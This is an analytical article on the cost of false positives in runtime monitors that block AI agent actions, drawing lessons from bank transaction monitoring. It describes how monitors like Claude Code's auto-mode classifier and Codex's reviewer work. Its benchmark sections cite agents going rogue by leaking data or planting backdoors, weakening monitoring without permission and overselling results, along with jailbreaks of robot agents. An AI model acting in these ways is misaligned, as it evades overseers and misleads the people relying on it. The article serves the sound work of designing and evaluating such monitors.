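# The cost of false positives in monitors that block AI agent actions, with lessons from bank transaction monitoring

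## What runtime monitors and bank monitoring systems do

A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions and can block them before they run. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands on a computer, edit files and send requests over the internet, often for long stretches with nobody watching. The monitor is meant to block the few actions that would do damage, but because most actions are harmless, it will also block some that should have gone ahead.

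Banks have had the same problem for decades. Transaction monitoring is a bank's automated search of customer transactions for signs of money laundering, the practice of passing off criminal proceeds as legitimate money. Few of these transactions are harmful, and most of the flags that bank staff review turn out to be false positives.

Agent monitors and banks' money-laundering systems differ mainly in timing. A money-laundering system mostly produces alerts, which send a transaction to a reviewer without necessarily stopping it, usually after the money has moved. An agent monitor produces blocks, which prevent an action or payment from going ahead. Sanctions screening of payments and the limits that brokers place on trading orders are closer to agent monitors in timing, since both act beforehand. Money-laundering monitoring is the more useful comparison for how institutions set thresholds,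 staff the review of alerts and come under pressure to loosen both.

### From a proposed deletion to a block

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches are on the user's own machine (local) and others are on a server that colleagues share (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

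For a long time the usual safeguard was a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an agent's action before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

In auto mode, Claude Code runs the command through a fixed sequence of checks, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. The user's standing rules come first. An allow rule lets a class of agent actions run without a prompt, a deny rule blocks a class outright, and an ask rule sends the action to the user for approval even in auto mode. Git, the program that manages the branches, deletes a remote branch through its push command, so an allow rule for every push command would have let the deletion run with no further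 check. With an ask rule for the same commands, the user would have had to approve the deletion first.

If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the user's working directory. It therefore lets the agent list the branches, but sends the command to delete them to the classifier, a second language model. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, compares the action with a list of block rules and exceptions, and checks whether the user authorised this particular step. Anthropic explains that the deletion is blocked because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. If the user had named the remote branches to delete, the classifier could have allowed the command.

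After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the obstacle. It might list the branches and ask the user which ones to delete. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, after which the agent may retry. The user can also type an approval, but Anthropic warns in its current documentation that the message must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, and that naming only the verb is not enough. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return.

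Some blocks involve no judgement about harm. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict, for example because of a timeout, Claude Code denies the action rather than running it unreviewed.

Whether the monitor was right to block the branch deletion depends on which branches the user meant, and the classifier can't determine that from the request or the command. If the user wanted the remote branches deleted, the block delayed useful work, but if the user meant the local ones, it prevented a loss that would also have affected colleagues.

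The monitor for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, covers a narrower set of actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the networks it can reach, and a separate reviewer agent checks only its requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, can refuse it again.

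Monitors can check an agent's actions after they happen as well as before. Microsoft's Defender security product covers business agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft, it blocks suspicious tool calls before they run, notifies the user and creates an alert. It also collects the agents' audit logs and searches them for suspicious activity, which is much closer to what a bank does.

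### From a cash deposit to a report

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and people sometimes split a large sum into smaller ones to avoid that report, a practice called structuring. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives an example of a filter that a bank might run to catch this. The filter would flag a customer who deposits $3,000 in cash ten times over 15 days. Each deposit is well below the limit, but together they total $30,000. The FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators write common examination standards, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

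The filter checks deposits that the bank has already accepted. Drawing on 63 interviews with specialists in compliance, regulation, law enforcement and related fields, *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) reports that monitoring platforms most often receive their data in daily, weekly or monthly batches. When the platform applies its rules to the batch, the ten deposits match a rule and trigger an alert.

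In the largest banks, the alert then enters a queue with up to three levels of review. Analysts at the first level remove the obvious false alerts. The FFIEC lists property sales, inheritances and gifts among the legitimate events that can trigger an alert because they are unusual for the account. A run of cash deposits may be a market trader's takings, which the analyst can check against the bank's records of the customer's business. If the explanation holds, the analyst closes the alert. US regulators have encouraged but not required banks to document a decision not to file a report, and a short statement is enough in most cases, according to *Suspicious Activity Governance*, guidance from the accounting firm Doeren Mayhew.

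If the deposits remain unexplained, the case goes to second-level analysts, who look for grounds for concern and can sometimes question the customer or another bank. Third-level investigators have more data and time. They can close the case, send it to the team that reviews customer records, or recommend a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a US bank must file with the government when it suspects crime. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that a bank must file a SAR for structuring only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade the cash-reporting rule, so the pattern of deposits alone is not enough.

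The process is slow by software standards. The bank normally has 30 days to file a report, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the platform raised the alert. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Filing does not freeze the account, and the bank decides whether to keep it open, sometimes at the request of the police. Nobody stops a deposit at any point in this process. Redhead notes that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards on money laundering, asks institutions only to report suspicious transactions, not to stop them.

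However, Redhead found a small but growing number of financial technology firms that hold payments in real time while they investigate. In June 2026, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines under which monitoring may include checks before, during and after a transaction, according to the law firm CMS in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Payment screening is a separate control. In *Transaction Screening*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells banks to screen while they can still stop the transaction, and certainly before they commit to moving the funds.

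### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Any check of this kind has four possible outcomes. The table lists them for an agent monitor, with invented counts for 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful.

| | Monitor blocks the action | Monitor lets the action run |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Correct block (8) | Miss (2) |
| **Harmless action** | False block (20) | Correct pass (970) |

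The base rate is the share of all actions or transactions that are harmful (here 10 in 1,000, or 1%). The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through (2 in 10, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor stops or flags (20 in 990, or about 2%). The false discovery rate is the share of stopped or flagged actions that turn out to be harmless (20 in 28, or about 71%).

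The last two rates divide the same 20 mistakes by different totals. A developer whose agent runs a thousand harmless commands will notice the 2%, while a reviewer who has to work through the blocked commands will notice the 71%.

Banks and Anthropic use "false positive rate" to mean different things. Banks use it for the proportion of alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious, which is a false discovery rate. Redhead puts it at roughly 70% to 95%. Anthropic uses it for the share of harmless actions that a classifier blocked, and reports a rate of 0.4% for auto mode on its employees' real traffic. Because one rate is a share of alerts and the other a share of harmless actions, the roughly 200-fold difference between them does not show that the agent monitor is more accurate. Neither rate can be calculated from OpenAI's snapshot. It shows seven denials in 720 reviews,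 a denial rate of about 1%, which is of little use for estimating error without a count of how many of the seven denied actions were harmless.

In the branch case, one can ask the user whether the action was harmless, but a bank can rarely find out whether a flagged transaction was. An investigator's decision to close an alert is a judgement, and the bank may never learn whether it was correct. As one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". Bank figures for false alerts therefore measure how well the alerts agree with the judgements of the bank's own investigators, and there are hardly any figures for missed laundering.

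A monitor's balance between false blocks and misses depends on its threshold, the score or amount above which it blocks or alerts. In the deposit example, the threshold is $30,000 over 15 days. Lowering it to $20,000 would flag more structuring and more market traders, while raising it would flag fewer of both. To find out what a threshold misses, banks review a sample of cases just below it, a practice called below-threshold testing. Auto mode's classifier returns a yes or a no, and Anthropic shifts the balance partly through the wording of its instructions, telling the first stage to "err on the side of blocking".

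### Why the banks' record is useful

Agent monitors are new. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, and auto mode has been a default only since August. Banks have worked under international monitoring standards since 1990 and have relied increasingly on automated systems over the past two decades. Redhead calls the available data on their performance "dismal". Interviewees' estimates of the share of alerts that lead to a report are mostly between 2% and 10%, and appear to have barely changed in several decades. This record may be more useful to designers of agent monitors than a record of success, because it covers what happens to thresholds and reviewers after years of mostly false alerts.

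Redhead cites an analysis by the advisory firm Duff and Phelps which found that 22% of regulatory fines in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific between 2015 and 2020 related to failures in monitoring and reporting. Some of these cases concerned how banks set their alert thresholds. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives suspicious activity reports (SARs), has penalised banks for capping the number of alerts at what their existing investigators could handle.

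Regulators take the same position in their instructions to examiners. Bank managers should be able to explain their thresholds and should test them periodically, and the FFIEC says the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

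## Why most blocks are false when harm is rare

Most of banks' money laundering alerts are false, largely because laundering is rare, so banks need large teams to review them. When nearly every transaction is harmless, even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones can produce more false alerts than there are real cases. The same is true of a monitor that blocks agent actions when harmful actions are rare.

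### Calculating the false discovery rate

Call the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false positive rate f, and suppose a monitor checks N actions. Of these, bN are harmful, and the monitor blocks (1 − m)bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it blocks f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the false blocks by all blocks cancels N and leaves:

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

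This formula is a form of Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability given new evidence. Here, the evidence is that the monitor blocked an action, and the formula gives the probability that the action was harmless.

Anthropic has published two of the three inputs for auto mode. The false positive rate is 0.4%, and the miss rate is 17%, measured on 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted. The base rate is unknown, so the table uses three assumed values for a million actions.

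| Harmful actions | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 98% |

The monitor's error rates are the same in every row. False blocks stay near 4,000 because almost all actions are harmless in every row, while correct blocks fall tenfold from one row to the next. At these error rates, false blocks outnumber correct ones when fewer than about 1 in 200 actions are harmful.

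Catching more harmful actions barely reduces the share of blocks that are false. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful action would lower that share from 83% to 80%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, from 0.4% to 0.04%, would lower it to 32%, even if detection did not improve. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor could wrongly block only about 1 in 12,000 harmless actions for half its blocks to be correct.

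People often overlook the base rate when they judge a test, an error known as base-rate neglect. Nair (2025), in *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring*, warns banks against it with the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that 1% of people have. If the test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, half of the positive results are false, even though a positive result sounds close to conclusive, and if the disease is any rarer, most of them are false.

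The base rate and the error rates have to refer to the same set of actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox let only 720 of 10,000 actions reach the Codex reviewer. If those 720 included every harmful action, harm would be about 14 times as common among them as among all actions. With an overall base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates, the share of blocks that are false would then fall from 83% to about 25%. The 25% figure is probably optimistic, because the harmless actions that reach the reviewer are likely to be the harder ones to judge.

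### How often agents do something harmful

One recent benchmark puts the share of true alerts much higher than most rows of the table would suggest. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on step-by-step records of coding-agent runs, some of which turn "rogue" partway through, for example by leaking data or creating a hidden way back into a system. The best monitor they tested, a language model that checks each step before it runs, flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. Assuming that 8.1% of runs are rogue, they calculate:

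0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60

So 60% of alerts are true and 40% are false. The error rates come from a separate set of 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, and the 5.6% false-alarm rate is based on six false alarms among the clean runs. With a sample that small, the actual rate could plausibly be from about 2.6% to 11.6%. The share of alerts that are true would be 76% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end.

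The larger doubt is about the 8.1%, which comes from a synthetic test set rather than observed use. Felicia and colleagues used language models to generate 7,935 runs and made 639 of them rogue. They call this rate realistic, even conservative, because other benchmarks report more failures, with 23.9% in ToolEmu and between 62.5% and 82.2% in AgentHarm. However, those benchmarks were designed to provoke failures, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. *StepShield* also explains that its runs are synthetic partly because genuine rogue events in production logs are "too rare for statistical evaluation". This is hard to reconcile with 8.1%, since at that rate a few thousand logged runs would contain hundreds of examples.

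Evidence from real use suggests a lower rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real transcripts and reports severe "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset. It also reports severe overselling of results in 1.8%, but a false claim of success is not an action that a monitor could block. OpenAI found a far lower rate when it monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about 1 in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate testing by OpenAI's own staff. None triggered the highest level of alert.

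Neither figure is a reliable base rate. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless sessions, those errors would make up about half of the 1.9%. OpenAI's count leaves out whatever its monitor missed or rated as less severe, and it comes from one company. Still, both figures are well below 8.1%, and the share of alerts that are true falls sharply as rogue runs become rarer. With the *StepShield* monitor's error rates, about 1 in 4 alerts would be true if 1.9% of runs were rogue, but only about 1 in 600 if 1 run in 10,000 were.

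These rates are for whole runs, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% is for single actions. *StepShield* counts a run as flagged if any of its steps triggers the monitor, and runs in the main test set average 12.7 steps. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 5.6% per run is roughly 0.45% per step, close to Anthropic's figure. The base rate of harm is also lower per action than per session. If 1.9% of sessions contain one harmful action each, and a session has 100 actions, about 1 action in 5,000 is harmful. At Anthropic's error rates, 96% of blocks would be false.

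The 60% is also slightly too high for a monitor that blocks, because an alert in a rogue run counts as true even if it came before the agent had done anything wrong. About 7% of the best monitor's detections were early, and counting them as false blocks lowers the 60% to about 56%. A monitor made of 847 fixed text patterns did much worse. It flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 78% of the clean ones, so only 9% of its alerts would be true at the 8.1% base rate. In rogue runs, it triggered on average five steps before the violation.

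Felicia and colleagues also tried other models as the judge. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the detection rate fell to 88%, but the false positive rate fell to 0.9%. By their formula, about 90% of its alerts would be true at a base rate of 8.1%. An operator who looked only at the detection rate would have chosen the other judge, which would have raised far more false alarms.

### Where the banks' 95% comes from

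The 90% to 95% "false positive" figure usually given for banks is a false discovery rate, so it is comparable to the last column of the table above, not to auto mode's 0.4%.

That comparison would be misleading, as a rough conversion shows. According to Redhead, the 2% to 10% of alerts that lead to a report amount to fewer than 0.005% of monitored transactions. Dividing the second figure by the first gives at most 5 to 25 alerts per 10,000 transactions, or 0.05% to 0.25%. A bank whose alerts are 95% false may therefore raise no more alerts per transaction than auto mode raises false blocks per harmless action. The conversion is rough because one alert can cover several transactions, like the ten cash deposits in the structuring example. It also doesn't show which system finds more of the harm.

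Many of the sources that quote the 90–95% figure did not measure it. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the software vendor DataVisor, attributes it to a report by the accounting firm PwC. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a Columbia University white paper, supports the same range with a footnote. Research papers on machine learning tend to open with some version of it, as the problem that their models will reduce:

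- *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) gives "over 90%" and cites an earlier paper, although it is a case study of a bank with alerts of its own.
- *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95% to 98%, from a report by other researchers.
- *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says that the share can exceed 98%, again with a citation.

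Redhead's table of industry estimates relies on four consultancies, PwC, EY, Bain and McKinsey. The PwC paper dates from September 2010 and may be the one Furst had in mind. Consultancies that help banks fix their monitoring have some incentive to report a high figure, as do software vendors. Redhead's interviewees, most of whom worked with monitoring systems, tended to give a slightly lower figure of 80% to 90%.

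Two surveys collected data from banks. EY (2018) interviewed compliance leaders in late 2017, mostly about their European operations, and published average outcomes for four lines of business.

| What happened to the alert | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a SAR | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Worth investigating, but no SAR | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Caused by a data error | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
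| Closed at the initial review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

The false discovery rate depends on what counts as a good alert. If any alert that merited investigation counts, about 77% of retail alerts in the survey were false. If only alerts that led to a suspicious activity report (SAR) count, 86% were false. For the markets business, which covers trading, the figures are 94% and 99.8%, respectively. The familiar 95% fits corporate banking on the stricter definition but is too high for retail banking on either. Rarity doesn't explain every false alert, since 15% of corporate alerts came from data errors, which a bank could correct without changing its alert thresholds.

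The largest count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, of 19 of its large US member banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. If each SAR came from one alert, about 96% of alerts led to no report. This is the best support for the 95% figure, but the assumption is shaky. The true share could be higher because some SARs start with an employee's tip instead of an automated alert, or lower because some combine several alerts. The institute also campaigns for changes to the reporting rules, so it has reason to stress waste. It was still citing the 2017 count after Congress reformed the law in 2020, which suggests that no better count had replaced it.

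The evidence that most alerts are false is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. A designer of agent monitors who needs a number could reasonably use a range of 75% to 96%, with a note on what counts as false.

The base rate was even lower when banks in the same survey screened payments and customers against US sanctions lists. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, and some banks found no true customer matches. If that median is a share of everything they screened, a filter that caught every true match and stopped only 1 in 10,000 legitimate items would still be wrong in 99.6% of its stops.

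### Why the label is weak both ways

All these bank figures rest on investigators' judgements, which can be wrong in both directions.

A closed alert does not prove that the customer was innocent. Under the standard process described in PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019), a bank treats an alert as a false positive and does no further work on it if the analyst does not find the activity suspicious. PwC has often found little or no reasoning in the analysts' notes, although it blames poor record-keeping more than a failure to investigate. It also reports the Swiss regulator's finding that a bank involved in the scandal over the Malaysian state fund 1MDB had accepted a client's explanation that a $20 million deposit was a "gift". If an analyst had closed an alert because of that explanation, the bank would have counted it as a false positive.

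A suspicious activity report (SAR) does not prove a crime, and the Bank Policy Institute describes SARs as "not reflections of guilt". Redhead found that pressure from regulators pushes banks towards defensive reporting, because they expect more blame for missing a report than for filing an unnecessary one. No one routinely corrects the "suspicious" label afterwards. According to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, SARs are usually assessed on what is visible at filing, such as clear writing and properly completed boxes, before the police have done anything with them.

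Later police action is also a poor test. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, in which about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Redhead also cites former senior officials who put immediate use at 1% to 2%. Yet GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These figures are compatible because most investigators may search the reports even if most individual reports go unused, and an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

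FinCEN has more recently publicised a 90% "effectiveness" figure and 63.9 million searches of its data in a year. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes warrantless searches of these records, objects that the 90% is only the share of surveyed officials who said they value the data. That objection seems right to me, whatever one thinks about warrants. Neither figure measures how many reports described a real crime.

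Label errors of this kind affect the false discovery rate much less than they affect misses. Suppose a bank closes 95 of every 100 alerts and reports the other five. Even if one in ten of the closed alerts were real laundering and all five reports were correct, about 85% of alerts would still be false. But the bank would be dismissing nearly two real cases for every one it reported.

The labels also limit what a machine-learning result can show. The model in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* removes 80% of false positives while keeping over 90% of true positives, but a true positive here is an alert that investigators reported, so the model has learned to reproduce their decisions, including any mistakes. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* has at least a partial check on its model, which scores alerts from 1 to 100 and automatically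 closes the lowest-scoring ones. A dedicated team then evaluates the closed alerts.

### How false blocks add up over a session

Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a developer's session. If a monitor has a probability f of falsely blocking each harmless action it checks, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in n such actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 0.4%, this probability is about 10% for a session of 26 actions and 33% for a session of 100, and it passes 50% at 173 actions.

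Long unattended runs go well past that point. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If that agent had made one checked action a minute, it would have had an 81% chance of at least one false block, with an average of 1.7 false blocks per run.

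False blocks are probably not independent of each other. A monitor that wrongly blocks an upload to a company's storage server is likely to block the next one too. Clustering leaves the total number of false blocks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer sessions. In 100 sessions of 100 actions each, the expected number of false blocks is 40. If the errors were independent, these would affect about 33 sessions, but if they came in groups of four, they would affect about ten. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, and with independent errors, any three consecutive harmless actions would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of triggering that pause. When a harmless session is paused this way, the three errors therefore almost certainly share a cause.

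Vorwerck also reports one of the few figures from a customer. At Gusto, a software company that serves small businesses, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode. This matches the calculation for 26 actions but does not confirm the 0.4% rate, because Gusto's figure includes correct denials and the article does not give the number of checked actions in a typical session. If half of the affected sessions contained only correct denials, then 5% of all sessions had a false block, which at a 0.4% rate would imply about 13 checked actions per session.

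Vorwerck treats the 10% as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. It can't show that, because false blocks alone would produce the same figure in sessions of 26 harmless actions. Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer, offers some support for the claim. He said that when auto mode stopped him, the agent had drifted from his request and the block made sense. But he is one satisfied user, quoted by the vendor. To separate correct blocks from false ones, Gusto would have to sample the denied actions and ask the people who ran those sessions whether they had wanted the agent to take each action.

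## What a false block costs and where the threshold should sit

A monitor can be worth running even if 98% of its blocks are false, because a false block may cost a few cents while missing a harmful deletion may cost thousands of dollars. The right threshold depends on how those two costs compare.

### When a block is worth its cost

Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless action, M the cost of letting a harmful one run, and p the probability that the action is harmful. A block is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Letting the action run has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

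p > F / (F + M)

If a false block costs $2 (F) and a missed harmful action costs $10,000 (M), the threshold is 2/10,002, or about 0.02%. The monitor should therefore block any action with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, it will make about 5,000 false blocks for each harmful action it stops, and those false blocks will cost about as much as the harmful action would have. A high false discovery rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the threshold is too low.

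The answer depends heavily on F. The table keeps M at $10,000 and assumes a price for each of four kinds of false block. Its last column uses the earlier case of a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 are harmful. In that case the monitor makes about 4,000 false blocks and 83 correct ones, and the correct ones prevent $830,000 of harm.

| What a false block costs | Assumed F | Block if the chance of harm exceeds | Cost of 4,000 false blocks |
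|---|---|---|---|
| One automatic retry | $0.05 | 1 in 200,000 | $200 |
| A short interruption | $2 | 1 in 5,000 | $8,000 |
| Ten minutes of a reviewer's time, at $60 an hour | $10 | 1 in 1,000 | $40,000 |
| A lost overnight run | $500 | 1 in 21 | $2,000,000 |

The monitor easily pays for itself in the first three rows but loses money in the fourth. It breaks even when a false block costs about $208. A good night's work is probably worth more than the $500, since the seven-hour run at Nuro that Vorwerck describes produced three pull requests (sets of code changes ready for review).

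F is an average over false blocks whose costs vary widely. If 1 in 100 ends an overnight run and the rest only require a retry, the average is about $5, and nearly all of it comes from the lost runs. An operator who wants to reduce F should start by fixing whatever causes a false block to end a run instead of requiring only a retry.

### The parts of F

According to Anthropic, a false block in auto mode "costs a single retry", because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. That is true only while the agent can continue. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, nobody can take over once auto mode reaches its limit on blocks, so a third false block in a row ends the whole run. Because consecutive false blocks usually share a cause, an operator can often prevent them by fixing a single setting.

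There is little data on how often agents recover after a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against manipulative conversations, reports that with one guard, 91.7% of blocked episodes still reached a safe outcome. But nearly all of those blocks came in adversarial episodes, and the benchmark counted none of the guard's blocks in harmless episodes as false. Recovery from a false block may be harder, since the blocked action could be the only way to do the job. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, limits retries and counts the task as failed if the guard approves none of them.

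If a person has to decide, F includes both the reviewer's time and the delay. An approval that takes one minute can hold up an agent for eight hours if the request arrives at 11 p.m.

F also includes the computing power that a retry uses. The cost of running the check is separate, because the operator pays it on every checked action, including those the monitor allows. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's extra computing.

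For banks, F is mostly wages. A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that more than 90% of an alert's cost typically comes from handling it, and the rest from generating it. Staff account for between 60% and nearly 80% of banks' spending on financial crime compliance. Redhead puts annual spending on monitoring and reporting at more than $54 billion across the main markets. This figure is rough because it applies a 30% share from a 2017 European survey to a 2020 estimate of total compliance spending.

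Labour dominates the cost because banks review so many alerts. Nineteen large US banks reviewed 16 million in 2017. At an assumed ten minutes each, that would have taken 2.7 million hours, enough work for nearly 1,500 full-time analysts.

Customers also bear part of a bank's F. A payment held for investigation can leave a supplier unpaid, whereas an alert raised after the money has moved doesn't delay the payment. A customer whose bank closes the account after a series of false alerts may lose far more than the analysts' time was worth. The compliance budget doesn't include these losses, so a bank that counts only its own costs when setting its threshold will underestimate F.

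### When a false block ends the task

The clearest measurements of lost work come from AI agents that control robots in simulated homes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guards on these agents in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They measured lost work with 300 harmless tasks, and protection with 300 harmful instructions rewritten using five kinds of jailbreak (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training).

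The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the robot's planner. The fourth column is the calculated share of tasks the robot would complete if false blocks fell at random and each one ended its task. It equals the unguarded completion rate of 61.87% multiplied by the share of tasks the guard did not block.

| Guard | Harmless tasks wrongly stopped | Harmless tasks completed | Completion if every false block ended the task | Harmful instructions carried out |
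|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.87% | – | 41.91% |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction | 2.68% | 59.20% | 60.2% | 17.69% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan and an image | 18.12% | 50.67% | 50.7% | 27.27% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan only | 26.76% | 45.15% | 45.3% | 18.21% |
| RoboSafe, checking each action | 74.92% | 20.74% | 15.5% | 15.07% |

For both versions of EMBGuard, the calculated rate is within 0.2 percentage points of the measured rate. In these tests, a false block made the robot fail the whole task, unless it would have failed anyway. RoboSafe did better than calculated, probably because it can have the robot make a new plan, although its runs took about 20 times as long as unguarded ones. The 2.67-point drop with Llama Guard is only about eight tasks and could be due to chance.

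Blocking more harmless tasks did not always prevent more harm. When it checked only the plan, EMBGuard stopped ten times as many harmless tasks as Llama Guard and still let through slightly more harm. On these results, no value of M would justify choosing plan-only EMBGuard over Llama Guard.

Compared with Llama Guard, RoboSafe prevented 2.6 more harmful outcomes per 100 attacks but caused 38 more failures per 100 harmless tasks. If 1 instruction in 1,000 is an attack, RoboSafe is the better choice only if a harmful outcome is at least about 15,000 times as bad as a failed household task. A house fire might be that bad, but a broken plate isn't. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe stopped 91% of harmless tasks, and the completion rate fell from 64.77% to 11.33%.

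A more precise check can sometimes avoid the trade-off. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards for agents that act on a database record that may have changed since they read it. Each guard faced 1,600 changes that left the agent's action safe. A guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked the action every time, and one that compared the record's version number blocked it 80% of the time. A third guard, which rechecked only the facts that made the action safe, never blocked it.

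All three guards stopped every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers specified. The third guard missed all five hazards outside those conditions, while the version check caught three.

### Why M should depend on the action

Using one threshold for every action is wasteful because the cost of a missed harmful action (M) varies far more than the cost of a false block (F). Suppose undoing a bad file edit costs $5, losing a production database costs $1 million, and F is $2. The monitor should then block the edit only if the chance of harm exceeds 29%, but block the database command if the chance exceeds 1 in 500,000. A single threshold of 0.02% would stop many edits that should be allowed. It would also let through database commands with an expected loss of up to $200 each to avoid a $2 interruption.

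Anthropic graded real sessions on a harm scale with a similar range. An overwritten scratch file scores 0, deleted rows in a production database score 7, and a leak of a company's entire source code scores 10. In one internal case, auto mode stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. If the jobs used 300 GPUs at $3 an hour each and lost a day's work, M would be about $22,000.

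Much of this variation comes from whether someone can undo the action. For a reversible action, M is the cost of undoing it plus any damage done in the meantime. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that can safely add an item to a cart but may need approval to place an order that would be expensive to return. Some actions can't be undone but can be compensated for, and others allow neither. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has taken an action of this kind, nothing it does later can avoid the cost.

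Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, although Claude made those classifications with a limited view of each customer's system. At that rate, a million actions include 8,000 irreversible ones. A strict monitor that checked only these and wrongly blocked 5% of them would make about 400 false blocks, compared with about 4,000 for a monitor that wrongly blocked 0.4% of all actions. However, the strict monitor would not stop reversible actions that do damage before anyone notices.

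It is also easy to overestimate what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Deleting a public message fails the third condition, because people may already have read it. Even a successful restoration can do harm. In one database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had since added.

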